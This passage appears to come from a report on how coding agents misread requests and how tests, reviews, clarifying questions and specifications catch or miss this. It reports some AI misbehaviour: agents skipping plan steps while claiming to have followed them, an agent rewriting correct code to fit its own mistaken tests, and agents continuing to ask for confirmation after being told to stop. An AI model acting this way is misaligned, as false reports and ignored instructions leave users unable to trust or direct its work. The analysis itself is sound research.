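If an agent can rewrite code in minutes, undoing a misunderstanding may take less work than finding it. In the physics project, the search took 33 sessions and the redesign took one. But conditions there made the repair easier, because the supervisor had a reference program that could confirm the new design and nobody else was using the old one yet.

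Without such a reference, people have to check the reworked code. In the 40-component example, the agent needs about three hours to rework 19 components. If a person then spends 20 minutes reviewing each one, the review adds more than six hours, which writing the code faster would not reduce.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this pressure at a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. Total volume tripled, but the number of human reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from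 a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviews largely filled the gap.

If this had let through many more serious errors, developers should have had to revert more changes, restoring the earlier code. He and colleagues found that reverts instead declined slightly as a share of all changes. In the one or two weeks after a change labeled as AI-written, developers were also no more likely to fix a bug than to add a new feature.

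This is good evidence against a sudden rise in obvious failures, but much weaker evidence about misunderstandings. Developers can revert a change only after someone notices that it is wrong, and a misread rule like the one in the delivery example can go unnoticed for far longer than two weeks. By then other changes may depend on it, and a developer will probably write a correction on top instead of reverting. The company's bug fixes per developer grew by an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for its output as a whole. He and colleagues had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether the fixes corrected old errors or new ones. They also warn that reverts and quick fixes are short-term measures that miss later defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

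InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes an October 2026 survey, which found that agents had sped up the writing of code but moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding code and maintenance. The research firm Coleman Parkes conducted the survey for Undo, which sells AI tools for finding the root causes of software failures and so profits if customers believe that finding errors is now the main problem.

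The survey's conclusion is plausible, and the physics project is consistent with it. But the survey relies on people's impressions and doesn't separate misunderstandings from ordinary bugs or from the effort of reading unfamiliar code. The company records that He and colleagues analyzed are stronger evidence that human checking has become scarcer. Neither source measured how many hours people spend finding a misunderstanding compared with undoing it.

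### What a code change cannot undo

Correcting the code is enough only if the misunderstanding affected nothing else. Suppose the shop's agent notices that most customers have the same billing and delivery address, concludes that the two always match, and moves all orders into a new database with a single address field. Correcting the program may take minutes, but the new database has no second address. A backup may have it for older orders, but the shop never recorded it for orders placed since the move and has to ask those customers.

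If researchers had used the physics program with the constant 0.27 to analyze a galaxy survey and published the results, they would have had to rerun the analysis and publish a correction. Other scientists might already have relied on the result, and some of them would never see the correction. The same applies to the shop's monthly tax report once the owner has sent the figures to the tax office.

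People may also come to depend on the wrong behavior. For example, the shop's bookkeeper might notice that the tax report is always too high and set up a spreadsheet that divides its figure by 1.2. When the agent corrects the report, the spreadsheet's figures will be too low. A program with more users is likely to have more of these workarounds, and the agent can't find them by searching the code.

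Some harm is already done by the time anyone notices it. If 400 customers have wrongly received free delivery, the shop has lost 2,000 euros and is unlikely to ask for it back. Boehm and Basili give an example of how large such losses could be. For a commercial billing system, they assume that lost sales, wasted working time, lawsuits and other effects of defects cost about as much as building and maintaining the software over its whole life.

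In the sessions that Tang and colleagues examined, few of the errors that developers noticed while working with an agent caused damage that was hard to reverse. Misunderstandings discovered only months later, after the code has reached customers, could do more harm. It therefore makes sense to check the agent's understanding just before it deletes data, publishes a result or releases a change to customers.

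## Why an agent's own tests tend to agree with its mistake

Coding agents usually test their work before they report back, but the tests may be based on the same false belief as the code. If the agent that overlooked stock splits writes a test that includes a split, the test will expect the same 50 percent loss that the program reports, and it will pass. When a developer later corrects the formula, the test will fail, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the correction broke something.

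### Copying the code and repeating the misreading

An agent can put the wrong expected answer into a test by copying it from the code, which is already in its context, or by misreading the request again. A model that took "return" to mean the change in the quoted price may well do so again, even if it never sees the code. Hiding the code therefore prevents copying but not a repeated misreading.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives a clear example of a model copying a fault into its test. In the study, 11 models wrote tests for 318 methods (small units of code) from Java projects, using both a faulty and a corrected version of each. One method should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents. The faulty version answers "false" if the program stores the two texts as different types of object, even when both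 read "abc". A model that saw this version wrote a test requiring "false", but when given the corrected version with the same instructions, it wrote a test requiring "true".

Developers often judge tests by coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. When the models wrote tests from faulty code, coverage was only weakly related to whether the tests found the fault. A test can run every line of the returns program and still expect the 50 percent loss.

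Tests can also copy a mistake indirectly. In their survey *LLM-Based Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out that a description generated from faulty code still comes from that code, even if the test writer sees only the description. An agent's notes about a project can carry an error into new tests in the same way. Liang, Gan and colleagues also warn against repairing a failing test by replacing its expected answer with the program's output, because this can hide the violation the test was meant to reveal.

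### Tests written before and after faulty code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, July 2026) measured how much seeing faulty code weakens a model's tests. The study used programming tasks from three benchmarks: HumanEval+ (164 Python problems), MBPP (974 introductory Python problems) and BigCodeBench (1,140 harder tasks that draw on 139 software libraries). It covered five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini.

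The researchers used faults that the models made themselves, rather than planting them. Each model wrote ten programs per task, at a setting that made its answers vary, and the researchers ran the programs on the benchmark's own tests. They kept programs that gave at least one wrong answer, and discarded any that crashed or failed more than half of the tests. If several faulty programs remained for a task, they chose the one that failed the fewest tests, since its fault would be the hardest to find.

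The models then wrote tests under two main conditions. In one, a single conversation contained the task, the faulty program as the model's own reply, and a request for tests. In the other, the model was given only the task description in a new conversation. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14 percent of the faults, compared with 25 percent for tests written from the description alone. The gap ranged from 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini and was statistically significant for all five models.

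Reading the code was enough to cause the drop, even when the model had no record of writing it. In new conversations, adding the faulty program to the description of what the code should do lowered detection by 13.2 points on average. Replacing the description with the program lowered it by 15.1 points. Once a model had the code, also giving it the description raised detection by only about 2 points.

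Konstantinou and colleagues also tried three prompting methods that might have made the models more careful:

- **Summarization:** the model describes the code in words before testing it.
- **Chain of thought:** the model reasons about the expected behavior and the cases worth testing.
- **Chain of verification:** the model writes tests, then answers questions meant to expose mistakes in them.

All three still gave the model the faulty code, and their fault detection rates were 13 to 16 points lower than with the description alone. Writing more tests did not help either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with verification questions and 4,374 from the description alone, but it found fewer faults with the questions.

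The best evidence of copying comes from the test inputs. Tests written from the description were often the least likely to use an input on which the faulty and correct programs behave differently, yet they were still the most likely to detect the fault. Tests written with the code in view therefore often used such an input but had the wrong expected answer. The researchers did not check the expected answers directly, but copying would produce this pattern.

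A detection rate of 25 percent is still low, though it would probably be higher for typical faults, because the researchers chose faults that were hard to find. Some of the misses may be repeated misreadings, since the test writer was still a model reading the same description. Others are tests that never tried an input that would expose the fault. The tasks in the experiment are short and self-contained, several of the models are small, and the faults include ordinary bugs as well as misunderstandings. The agreement among five models makes the direction of the effect fairly convincing, but its size could be quite different for a leading model working on a large project.

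### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose that an agent misreads a request with probability *p*, and that whoever writes the tests also misreads it with probability *p*. If their errors are independent, both misread it with probability *p*². If the errors have a correlation of *r*, the probability is

*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

To see why, score each of them 1 for a misreading and 0 otherwise. Each score has an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both misread, minus *p*². The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, and rearranging that gives the formula. With *p* = 0.1, the results are:

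| Correlation *r* | Both misread the request | Agent's misreadings that the test writer does not share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Reducing the correlation between errors can help more than reducing the error rates. If both error rates fall from 10 to 5 percent while the correlation *r* stays at 0.5, both misread the same request 2.6 percent of the time. If the error rates stay at 10 percent but *r* falls to zero, the figure is 1 percent.

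Two readers can make correlated errors without any contact. Suppose a fifth of all requests are ambiguous, each reader has an even chance of misreading an ambiguous one, and neither misreads the rest. Each then misreads 10 percent of requests, and both misread the same 5 percent, a correlation of about 0.44. Clearer requests would reduce these shared errors, but keeping the readers apart would not.

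The formula gives the worst case, because two readers can be wrong in different ways. If the agent believes that the shop's totals exclude tax and the test writer believes that they include delivery, some tests will probably fail and somebody will investigate. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measured how often two wrong readings coincide when a model translates a task into a formal specification, which is written in a mathematical language. When two specifications in the same formal language were both wrong, they had the same meaning in 25.23 percent of pairs on the HumanEval+ benchmark and 10.07 percent on LiveCodeBench. Using a different formal language for each specification lowered these figures to 21.88 and 5.72 percent. Many pairs of wrong readings therefore differ, which could alert someone, but two readers who are both wrong about a yes-or-no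 question, such as whether a total includes tax, must give the same answer.

### Independently written programs that fail together

Long before language models existed, engineers tried to make software safer by having several teams write the same program independently. In this method, called N-version programming, the system uses the answer that most versions give. The method works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1984 and published the results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

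Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that examines radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be included in the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

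Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the others were all right on more than 99 percent of the inputs. Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed together. Even if each program had failed independently on 1 percent of inputs, eight or more would have failed together only about once in five billion tests. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately make the same mistakes, for example in handling boundary conditions. When they asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

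Some proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described their work inaccurately.

The students had a better specification than most coding agents get. Knight and Leveson had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities. Students could also email questions, and if a question revealed a general flaw, everyone received the answer. A one-line request to an agent leaves much more room for a shared misreading.

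*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to language models. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. For each pair of faulty programs, the researchers compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. For example, if two programs each fail 2 of 10 tests, they should share 0.4 failures on average. The share of pairs that failed together significantly more often than expected by chance was 65.9 percent on ordinary inputs and 71.78 percent on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

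Some of this overlap arises because certain tests are harder than others, just as certain requests are easier to misread. But researchers who examined about 650 of the programs by hand found that many also shared the same underlying mistake. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most failed because they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Contest problems precisely specify one correct behavior, so these shared mistakes occurred even without a vague request.

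### Writing tests first and in a separate session

The results of Konstantinou and colleagues show that starting a new session is not enough if the test writer can still see the code. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviews of finished work by planting 150 errors in 30 programs and documents. The model that had produced the work scored 28.6 percent when it reviewed in a new session and 27.1 percent in the original one, on a measure that combines errors found with false reports avoided. The difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is imperfect because the reviewer in the new session also lacked the original request, but it gives little reason to expect a new session alone to help much.

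Writing tests from the request before any code exists prevents them from copying the code's mistakes, but they may still miss errors because they don't try enough inputs. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models detailed specifications of 165 applications and asked for complete sets of tests. They then ran the tests on versions of each application with planted faults, each designed to break a single requirement. Tests from the best model, Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5 percent of the faults, and those from GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1 percent.

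The models had mostly understood the specifications. About 96 percent of Claude Opus 5's tests passed on the correct application, and programs that it wrote from the same specifications passed 92 percent of the reference tests. The more common problem was that the models' tests left out combinations of inputs. One application has a search command that accepts several files, and a planted fault made it ignore the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command only with a single file, so its tests passed.

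These specifications had a median length of about 5,600 words and were far more detailed than what most users provide. When the researchers replaced them with the developers' own documentation on 30 of the applications, the share of faults that GPT-5.6 Sol caught fell from 25.5 to 4.0 percent. Writing tests first is therefore likely to help much less when the request leaves most of the behavior unstated.

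### Using a different model

A different model may not repeat the first model's misreading. Nogueira and colleagues measured the benefit of mixing models by letting three programs vote on each answer. When the same model wrote all three, voting achieved 27 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. With a mixture of models, it achieved 44 percent. Changing the programming language helped less, and changing the prompt style made almost no difference.

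Mixing models was still no substitute for using a good one. The most reliable pair of models, when combined, gave fully correct results 97 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the better model alone. Egashira and colleagues found a modest gain from mixing: Claude Opus 5's tests caught 54 percent of all planted faults across the applications, and adding tests from two other models raised this to 59 percent.

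Song's results were more favorable. One review by the original model plus one by a different model found 56.7 percent of the planted errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two reviews by the original model. But the pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest of the other models, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from the difference between the two models.

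It is unclear whether different models' errors will become more or less independent as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, largely from multiple-choice questions, that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming tasks, stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than weaker ones. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and Nogueira and colleagues did not include the largest models of 2026, so neither result settles what would happen with today's leading agents. Using another developer's model to write the tests is a reasonable precaution, but it cannot give either model a fact that both lack.

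### Bringing in an outside reference

An outside reference can supply such a fact. It may be a list of rules, a published standard, a set of real examples or an existing program. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, tested the value of written rules. Two Claude models wrote small functions from short requests that left out edge cases, and 30 of the 48 results were faulty. One of the two models then wrote tests for all the functions without seeing the code. Only its instructions varied:

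| What the test writer received | Faulty programs caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 |
| The request, with twice as many tests to write | 3 |
| The request and a reminder to test edge cases and invalid inputs | 18 |
| The request and the rules, as a paragraph | 27 |
| The request and the rules, as a list with one test per rule | 30 |

Without the rules, the test writer sometimes made up requirements. One function had to format a duration, and the correct output for exactly one hour was "1h". The tests written from the request and the reminder required "1h 0m 0s", and the agent then changed the code to match them. On three other tasks, tests written without the rules rejected correct code in 33 percent of checks, while tests based on the rules never did.

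Haeri and Ghelichi designed most of these tasks so that the rules contained information missing from the request, which makes a large gain unsurprising. But the gain was even larger on six tasks whose edge cases came from published standards, such as the one for ISBN book numbers. On those tasks, tests caught every fault with the rules and 32 percent without them. On eight tasks where the algorithm was the hard part, the models made no mistakes, so the rules could not improve the results.

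The rules also have to be right and complete. Removing the rules about invalid inputs reduced detection from 30 faulty programs to 6. After a wrong rule that classed the faulty behavior as correct was added, the remaining correct rules still exposed all 30, but 15 of the 87 tests had wrong expected answers. Asking a model to work out the rules from the request recovered only part of the benefit, because the model mostly restated the normal case, and the missing knowledge had to come from another source.

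A reference program can also supply expected answers, but the test writer still has to choose which inputs to try. When Egashira and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the correct application as well as the specification, the share of its tests with correct expectations rose from 94.4 to 98.4 percent. The share of planted faults its tests caught barely changed, from 37.7 to 38.1 percent.

Separate test examples are useful even when a program comes with a mathematical proof. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes cases where a proof checker accepted a program even though the model's statement of the correct result was too weak. One statement wrongly allowed results below −1, and separate test examples revealed the problem.

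People can also settle the expected behavior before the agent starts. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) describes a project to generate 44 Python modules, in which the most important change was to set the required behavior in advance and refer questions about it to a person. Together with automated checks and limits on repair attempts, this removed the most persistent sources of new errors and of work wrongly reported as finished. For the returns program, one brokerage statement covering a stock split would be enough to show that the expected answer is zero.

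## Bringing the agent's understanding into the open before it builds

A reference such as the brokerage statement helps only if somebody thinks to look for it. Before writing any code, an agent can show the user how it understands the task by asking a question, restating the request, presenting a plan or working through an example. The user can then correct a misreading in a sentence or two, because no code or data depends on it yet. In experiments, agents succeed considerably more often when a user answers their questions, but many don't ask any.

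### What each method shows the user

The owner of the online shop, who meant 100 euros of goods before tax, might see any of the following:

| Method | What the owner sees | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "Does the 100 euros include sales tax?" | A gap that the agent has noticed |
| Restatement with assumptions | "Delivery is free when the order total is over 100 euros. I assume totals exclude tax." | A false belief that the agent can put into words |
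| Plan for approval | "I will change the delivery charge and add two tests, but leave the checkout page alone." | Missing steps, unwanted work, or changes to the wrong part of the system |
| Input–output example | "Goods for 90 euros plus 18 euros of tax: delivery is free. Is that right?" | A wrong result in that case, whatever belief caused it |

An agent asks a clarifying question only if it notices that something is unclear. It can restate its understanding without noticing, since it can list a belief it doesn't doubt, but the wording may still hide the problem. If the agent wrote only the first sentence of the restatement, the owner would probably agree, because it is nearly what the owner asked for.

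An example with actual amounts is harder to misread, but the agent has to pick one where the two readings give different answers. An order for 60 euros would get the same answer under both.

Plans are most useful for larger jobs. In the physics project, if the agent had written in a plan that it would average over the angle before applying the damping, a cosmologist could have objected before it built the program that way. The shop owner would learn very little from a plan that lists only the functions to change.

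### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose the agent has misread the request with probability *p*, undoing the resulting work would take time *R*, and a question costs the user time *c*. The agent should ask when

*p* × *R* > *c*

If there is a 10 percent chance of a misreading that would take five hours to rework, the expected loss is 30 minutes, so a two-minute question is well worth asking. The question would be worth asking at any chance above 2/300, or about 0.7 percent. If the rework would take only ten minutes, the expected loss is one minute, so the agent should make its best guess and carry on. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of decision as a value-of-information problem, in which someone spends time or other resources to reduce uncertainty before acting.

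The formula assumes that the question would reveal any misreading. If it would reveal only one in three, the expected saving falls to 10 minutes, which still justifies asking. *R* should also include any harm done before somebody notices the error, and it depends on the kind of work. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) points out that a gap in a request for a whole new project can affect its architecture and interfaces, whereas a gap in a request for a small fix usually affects only local behavior.

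Interrupting the owner can delay the work by far more than two minutes. If the agent stops at midnight and the owner replies at eight, the agent loses a night of working time, as happened when Lynch's agent stopped to ask what to name a branch. In such cases the agent can write down its assumption and continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

The rule is weak because it relies on the agent's own estimate of *p*, which a misunderstanding tends to make too low. If the true chance of a misreading is 10 percent but the field name "total" leads the agent to put it at 0.5 percent, the agent calculates an expected loss of 1.5 minutes and does not ask. Models also judge finished code poorly. Cuadron and Gupta found that models correctly judged whether it was correct only 53 percent of the time.

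*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar rule to tasks outside programming. At every step, the agent rates from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open, and it must ask for clarification if the rating reaches a set threshold. An overconfident agent will still rate this too low and not ask. A user can avoid relying on the agent to notice its own uncertainty by requiring a restatement or a few examples for every job above a certain size.

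### Tasks with details removed

Most experiments on clarification start from a complete task, remove some of the information and give what was removed to a simulated user, who reveals it if the agent asks. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) did this with 500 reported software problems that people had already checked for completeness. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a short summary and also played the user, with access to the full report. Agents worked from the full report, the summary alone, or the summary with a requirement to question the user.

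All six models solved significantly more problems when they questioned the user than when they had only the summary. The largest relative gain was 74 percent. When it asked questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent of its own.

In another experiment, agents received either the full report or the summary and could choose whether to ask. A neutral instruction merely allowed questions, and a strong one called them critical to success. Ideally, both of these error rates would be zero:

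| Model | Did not ask about a summary: neutral / strong | Asked about a full report: neutral / strong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 18% | 8% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 10% | 0% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 66% | 0% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% / 94% | 30% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 6% | 46% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

Strong encouragement helped Claude Sonnet 4 tell the two kinds of report apart, but it led Llama to ask about nearly everything. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it was about as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at solving complete tasks. A model can therefore be good at writing code without tending to ask for missing information.

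The questions also varied in usefulness. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and limited their questions to what they could not find there. DeepSeek's questions were often about implementation details that a user would not know, and Llama's were vague, such as whether any workarounds existed. Claude Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information from about four questions as Qwen 3 Coder got from six.

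These gains may be larger than they would be in ordinary use. The summaries left out code snippets and error messages that real users often include even in vague reports. The simulated user also had information about which files needed changing, and was probably more cooperative than a busy person.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, removed chosen categories of information from reports instead of shortening everything. Across 700 altered reports, the success rate of an agent that could not ask questions fell from 43.8 to 23.7 percent. The absence of error messages and similar evidence of the bug was most strongly associated with agent failure, although the differences between categories were not statistically clear. For a fix to existing code, "What error do you see?" may therefore be a better first question than a general request for more detail.

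*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests six models on 419 programming problems made ambiguous by deleting one to three necessary details from each. For example, if a program must output "the square of A + B", and A is 2 and B is 3, the answer could be 25 or 7. Other problems omit the unit of a result, the rule for breaking ties, or whether a range includes its endpoints. The models performed much worse on the ambiguous problems than on the originals, but improved when they could ask questions. Extra reasoning improved their code but barely improved their ability to spot missing details. They were also markedly worse at clarifying problems with several details missing.

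### Gaps that appear only once work begins

Some gaps in a request become apparent only when the agent looks at the system. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on such gaps with 150 software tasks and 150 database queries. People planted three to five gaps in each task by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. For example, a query might ask for "quick pit stops" in motor racing without saying how short a quick stop is. An agent could ask a simulated person for help, but it received an answer only if its question concerned one of the planted gaps.

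Given all the information, four leading models solved 67 to 85 percent of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 1 to 9 percent. On database queries, they succeeded 86 to 91 percent of the time with all the information and 5 to 39 percent when they had to decide what to ask.

This collapse makes the models look worse at asking questions than they are, because an agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task. On the software tasks, the models resolved between 24 and 36 percent of the gaps. If an agent has an independent 35 percent chance of resolving each of four gaps, it resolves all four in only 1.5 percent of attempts. Between 26 and 57 percent of the models' questions on these tasks were relevant.

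When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 ask questions about the database tasks without access to the databases, the share of gaps it found fell from 61 to 11 percent. An agent that asks all its questions before looking at the existing system will therefore miss many important ones, and a plan it writes at that stage may miss them too. The agent should read the system first, ask before it edits anything, and ask again if a new gap appears.

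Newer models do much better. As of early December 2026, Scale Labs' leaderboard for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* lists scores of about 80 percent for Muse Wonder 1.0, 77 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The scores are unlabeled but appear to be the share of tasks solved. They are only roughly comparable with the earlier figures, since the leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 38 percent, against about 24 percent in the original results. Even so, models have clearly become better at asking for help since April. One reason may be that developers can train them to do it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions about database tasks, and it also improved on software tasks.

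The software around a model also affects whether it asks questions. The benchmark's instructions say that a knowledgeable person is available and tell the agent to ask when it cannot resolve something. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of task in May with commercial coding agents in their default form. The agents rarely used their built-in tools for asking questions, partly because some products discouraged or prevented questions once the agent moved from planning to writing code.

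Codex solved 7 percent of the tasks by default and 53 percent after the researchers added instructions saying that it must ask questions and would fail otherwise. With the same instructions, Claude Code went from 3 percent to only 12 percent. It responded more to a rule against inferring missing answers from existing code, but its best result with any instructions was 15 percent. An instruction that works well in one product may therefore not work as well in another.

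### Answers that arrive late

Gulati and colleagues measured how quickly an answer becomes less useful as an agent works. They removed information from tasks and supplied it after the agent had taken 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the actions typically needed. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results didn't depend on whether they noticed that information was missing.

On software tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts 86 percent of the time when the answer came 10 percent of the way through, 71 percent when it came 90 percent of the way through, and 46 percent when it never came. Each of these figures is based on only about 21 task-model pairs. Success fell more steeply on short tasks that required a series of calls to other programs, from 78 percent with an early answer to 39 percent with a late one, about the same as with no answer.

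For missing goals, inputs or rules, the software results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer. A coding agent can often still rewrite its work, so a user who notices a misreading late should still correct it. Correcting it early wastes less work. On the software tasks, the average number of wasted actions before the answer rose from 0.7 to 10.4 as the answer came later.

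In a separate test using simulated office work, agents could choose to ask questions, but they usually asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43 percent of the way through GPT-5.2's sessions and 50 percent of the way through Claude's.

### Confirming examples before accepting code

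TiCoder lets users clarify a request by judging examples. *Intent Formalization* (2026) explains that TiCoder first generates several candidate programs, then looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It turns these into tests and asks the user to mark each one as right, wrong or undefined. It then discards any program that fails a test the user marked as right.

In one example, a user wants to find the elements that two lists share. For [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the answer is clearly [2, 3]. But the request is ambiguous when elements repeat. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 1, 3], one program may return [1, 1] and another [1]. The user can reject [1, 1] and so decide how to handle duplicates without reading any code. The confirmed examples can stay in the project as tests.

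*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) reports a user study with 15 programmers. Participants were about twice as likely to judge correctly whether AI-generated code worked when they used TiCoder, and they reported less mental effort. In a larger experiment with idealized, simulated users, five rounds of feedback raised the share of problems solved on the first try by an average of 46 percentage points across four models and two sets of Python problems.

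*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) describes an earlier version of the system. In that version, a single answer from a simulated user raised accuracy by 22 to 25 percent, depending on the problem set, and five answers raised it by 38 to 54 percent.

The user study is encouraging but small, and the problems were short functions. Unlike the simulated users, real users also make mistakes when they judge examples. A more basic limit is that TiCoder finds ambiguity by comparing candidate programs. If every candidate for the shop's delivery rule uses the total with tax, they will all give the same result for the 90-euro order, and TiCoder won't ask the user about it. Examples from the user's records, such as last month's receipts, don't have this limitation.

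### Too many questions

An agent that asks about everything can waste more of the user's time than it saves. If each of 20 questions takes two minutes and removes a 0.5 percent chance of losing five hours, the questions take 40 minutes and save an expected 30. Some developers don't want to be asked at all. Tang and colleagues found cases of agents that kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them to stop.

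Asking fewer and better questions can reduce this burden. *ClarEval* (2026) compares three models' responses to a vague request to "organize" a list. One asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Another took three turns to reach that question, and the third sorted the list by ID without asking. In *Asking What Matters*, further questions often didn't help or even lowered the success rate, because the answers added irrelevant information. The researchers trained a small model to ask important, answerable questions. Its questions led to the same success rate as GPT-5's, with an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

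Another approach, used in *CONTRA* (2026), is to generate many questions and keep only those whose answers would change the program's behavior. With a limit of five questions per task, *CONTRA* did better than three other methods on the problems from Fang and colleagues. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) reports that a system of several agents asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Asking only when it matters therefore seems achievable, though these benchmark results don't measure how much interruption real users will accept.

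### Users who do not know what they need

Clarifying questions can recover only what the user knows. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online checkout that keeps timing out. The user asks the agent to retry failed payments. But the payment records show that the first payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation has been lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user doesn't know this, so they couldn't answer a question about it.

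Liu and colleagues examined 100 real sessions and found that 56 percent of the initial requests left out requirements that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred 52 percent of the useful later additions from the project itself. This partly addresses the objection, since the agent can often investigate when the user has no answer.

Current agents don't do this reliably. The researchers built 64 software and research tasks in which the user misunderstood or did not know some of the requirements, but the agent could discover all of them in the project. Eight leading models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower than when they received the full requirements. Giving the models reports of what had gone wrong, across four submissions, did not close the gap. Telling them to treat the request as evidence of what the user needed, instead of following it literally, raised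 the share of requirements they met by 16 to 34 percentage points. Most of the remaining failures occurred because agents didn't find or didn't use available evidence.

Users may also discover what they want by seeing a result they dislike. The software consultant Hodgson (2025), in *Why Your AI Coding Assistant Keeps Doing It Wrong*, describes often writing a more precise request only after a loose one gave a disappointing result. A quick trial version can therefore help reveal what the user wants, as a question would, provided that the user treats it as disposable and no later work depends on it.

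### Plans that people approve without understanding them

Approval of a plan shows only that the user did not object. A user may approve a long plan after skimming it, or without the knowledge to judge it, and the agent will then treat any misreading in it as settled. A plan also can't include a requirement that the agent hasn't discovered. Liu and colleagues also tried a mode in which the agent plans before it acts, and found that this did not make up for the missing requirements.

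The agent may also depart from a good plan. DAPLab's *vibe coding needs policy enforcement* (2026) describes agents that skip steps in their plan but say they followed it. The user therefore needs to check that the plan matches the request and that the result matches the plan.

A plan is easier to judge if it describes consequences. The shop owner can't judge a change to the delivery function, but can say whether an order with 90 euros of goods should ship free. The plan can start with two or three such cases, then list any deletions and any changes that would be hard to reverse. This helps the owner check whether the plan matches what they want, but a plan that depends on accounting or physics still needs a reader who knows the subject.

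### Specifications that carry a mistake forward

Some developers write a full specification before any code. In Osmani's *My LLM coding workflow going into 2026*, the model first questions the user until the requirements and unusual cases are clear. It then compiles the answers into a specification that also covers the data and the testing strategy. A model turns the specification into a plan of small tasks, which Osmani revises before coding starts. Later sessions then have a better starting point than a partly remembered conversation.

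A specification can carry a false belief into later work, as the agent's note about the shop's totals did. Because the mistake is written down in one place, the owner can correct it by changing a line, but only if they read the specification.

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a specification under 1,500 words, or 15 minutes of reading. It also suggests giving the same specification to two engineers or two models and comparing how their programs behave. Any difference reveals an ambiguity that the specification needs to resolve. Agreement is weaker evidence that the specification is clear, because both programs may share the same mistake.

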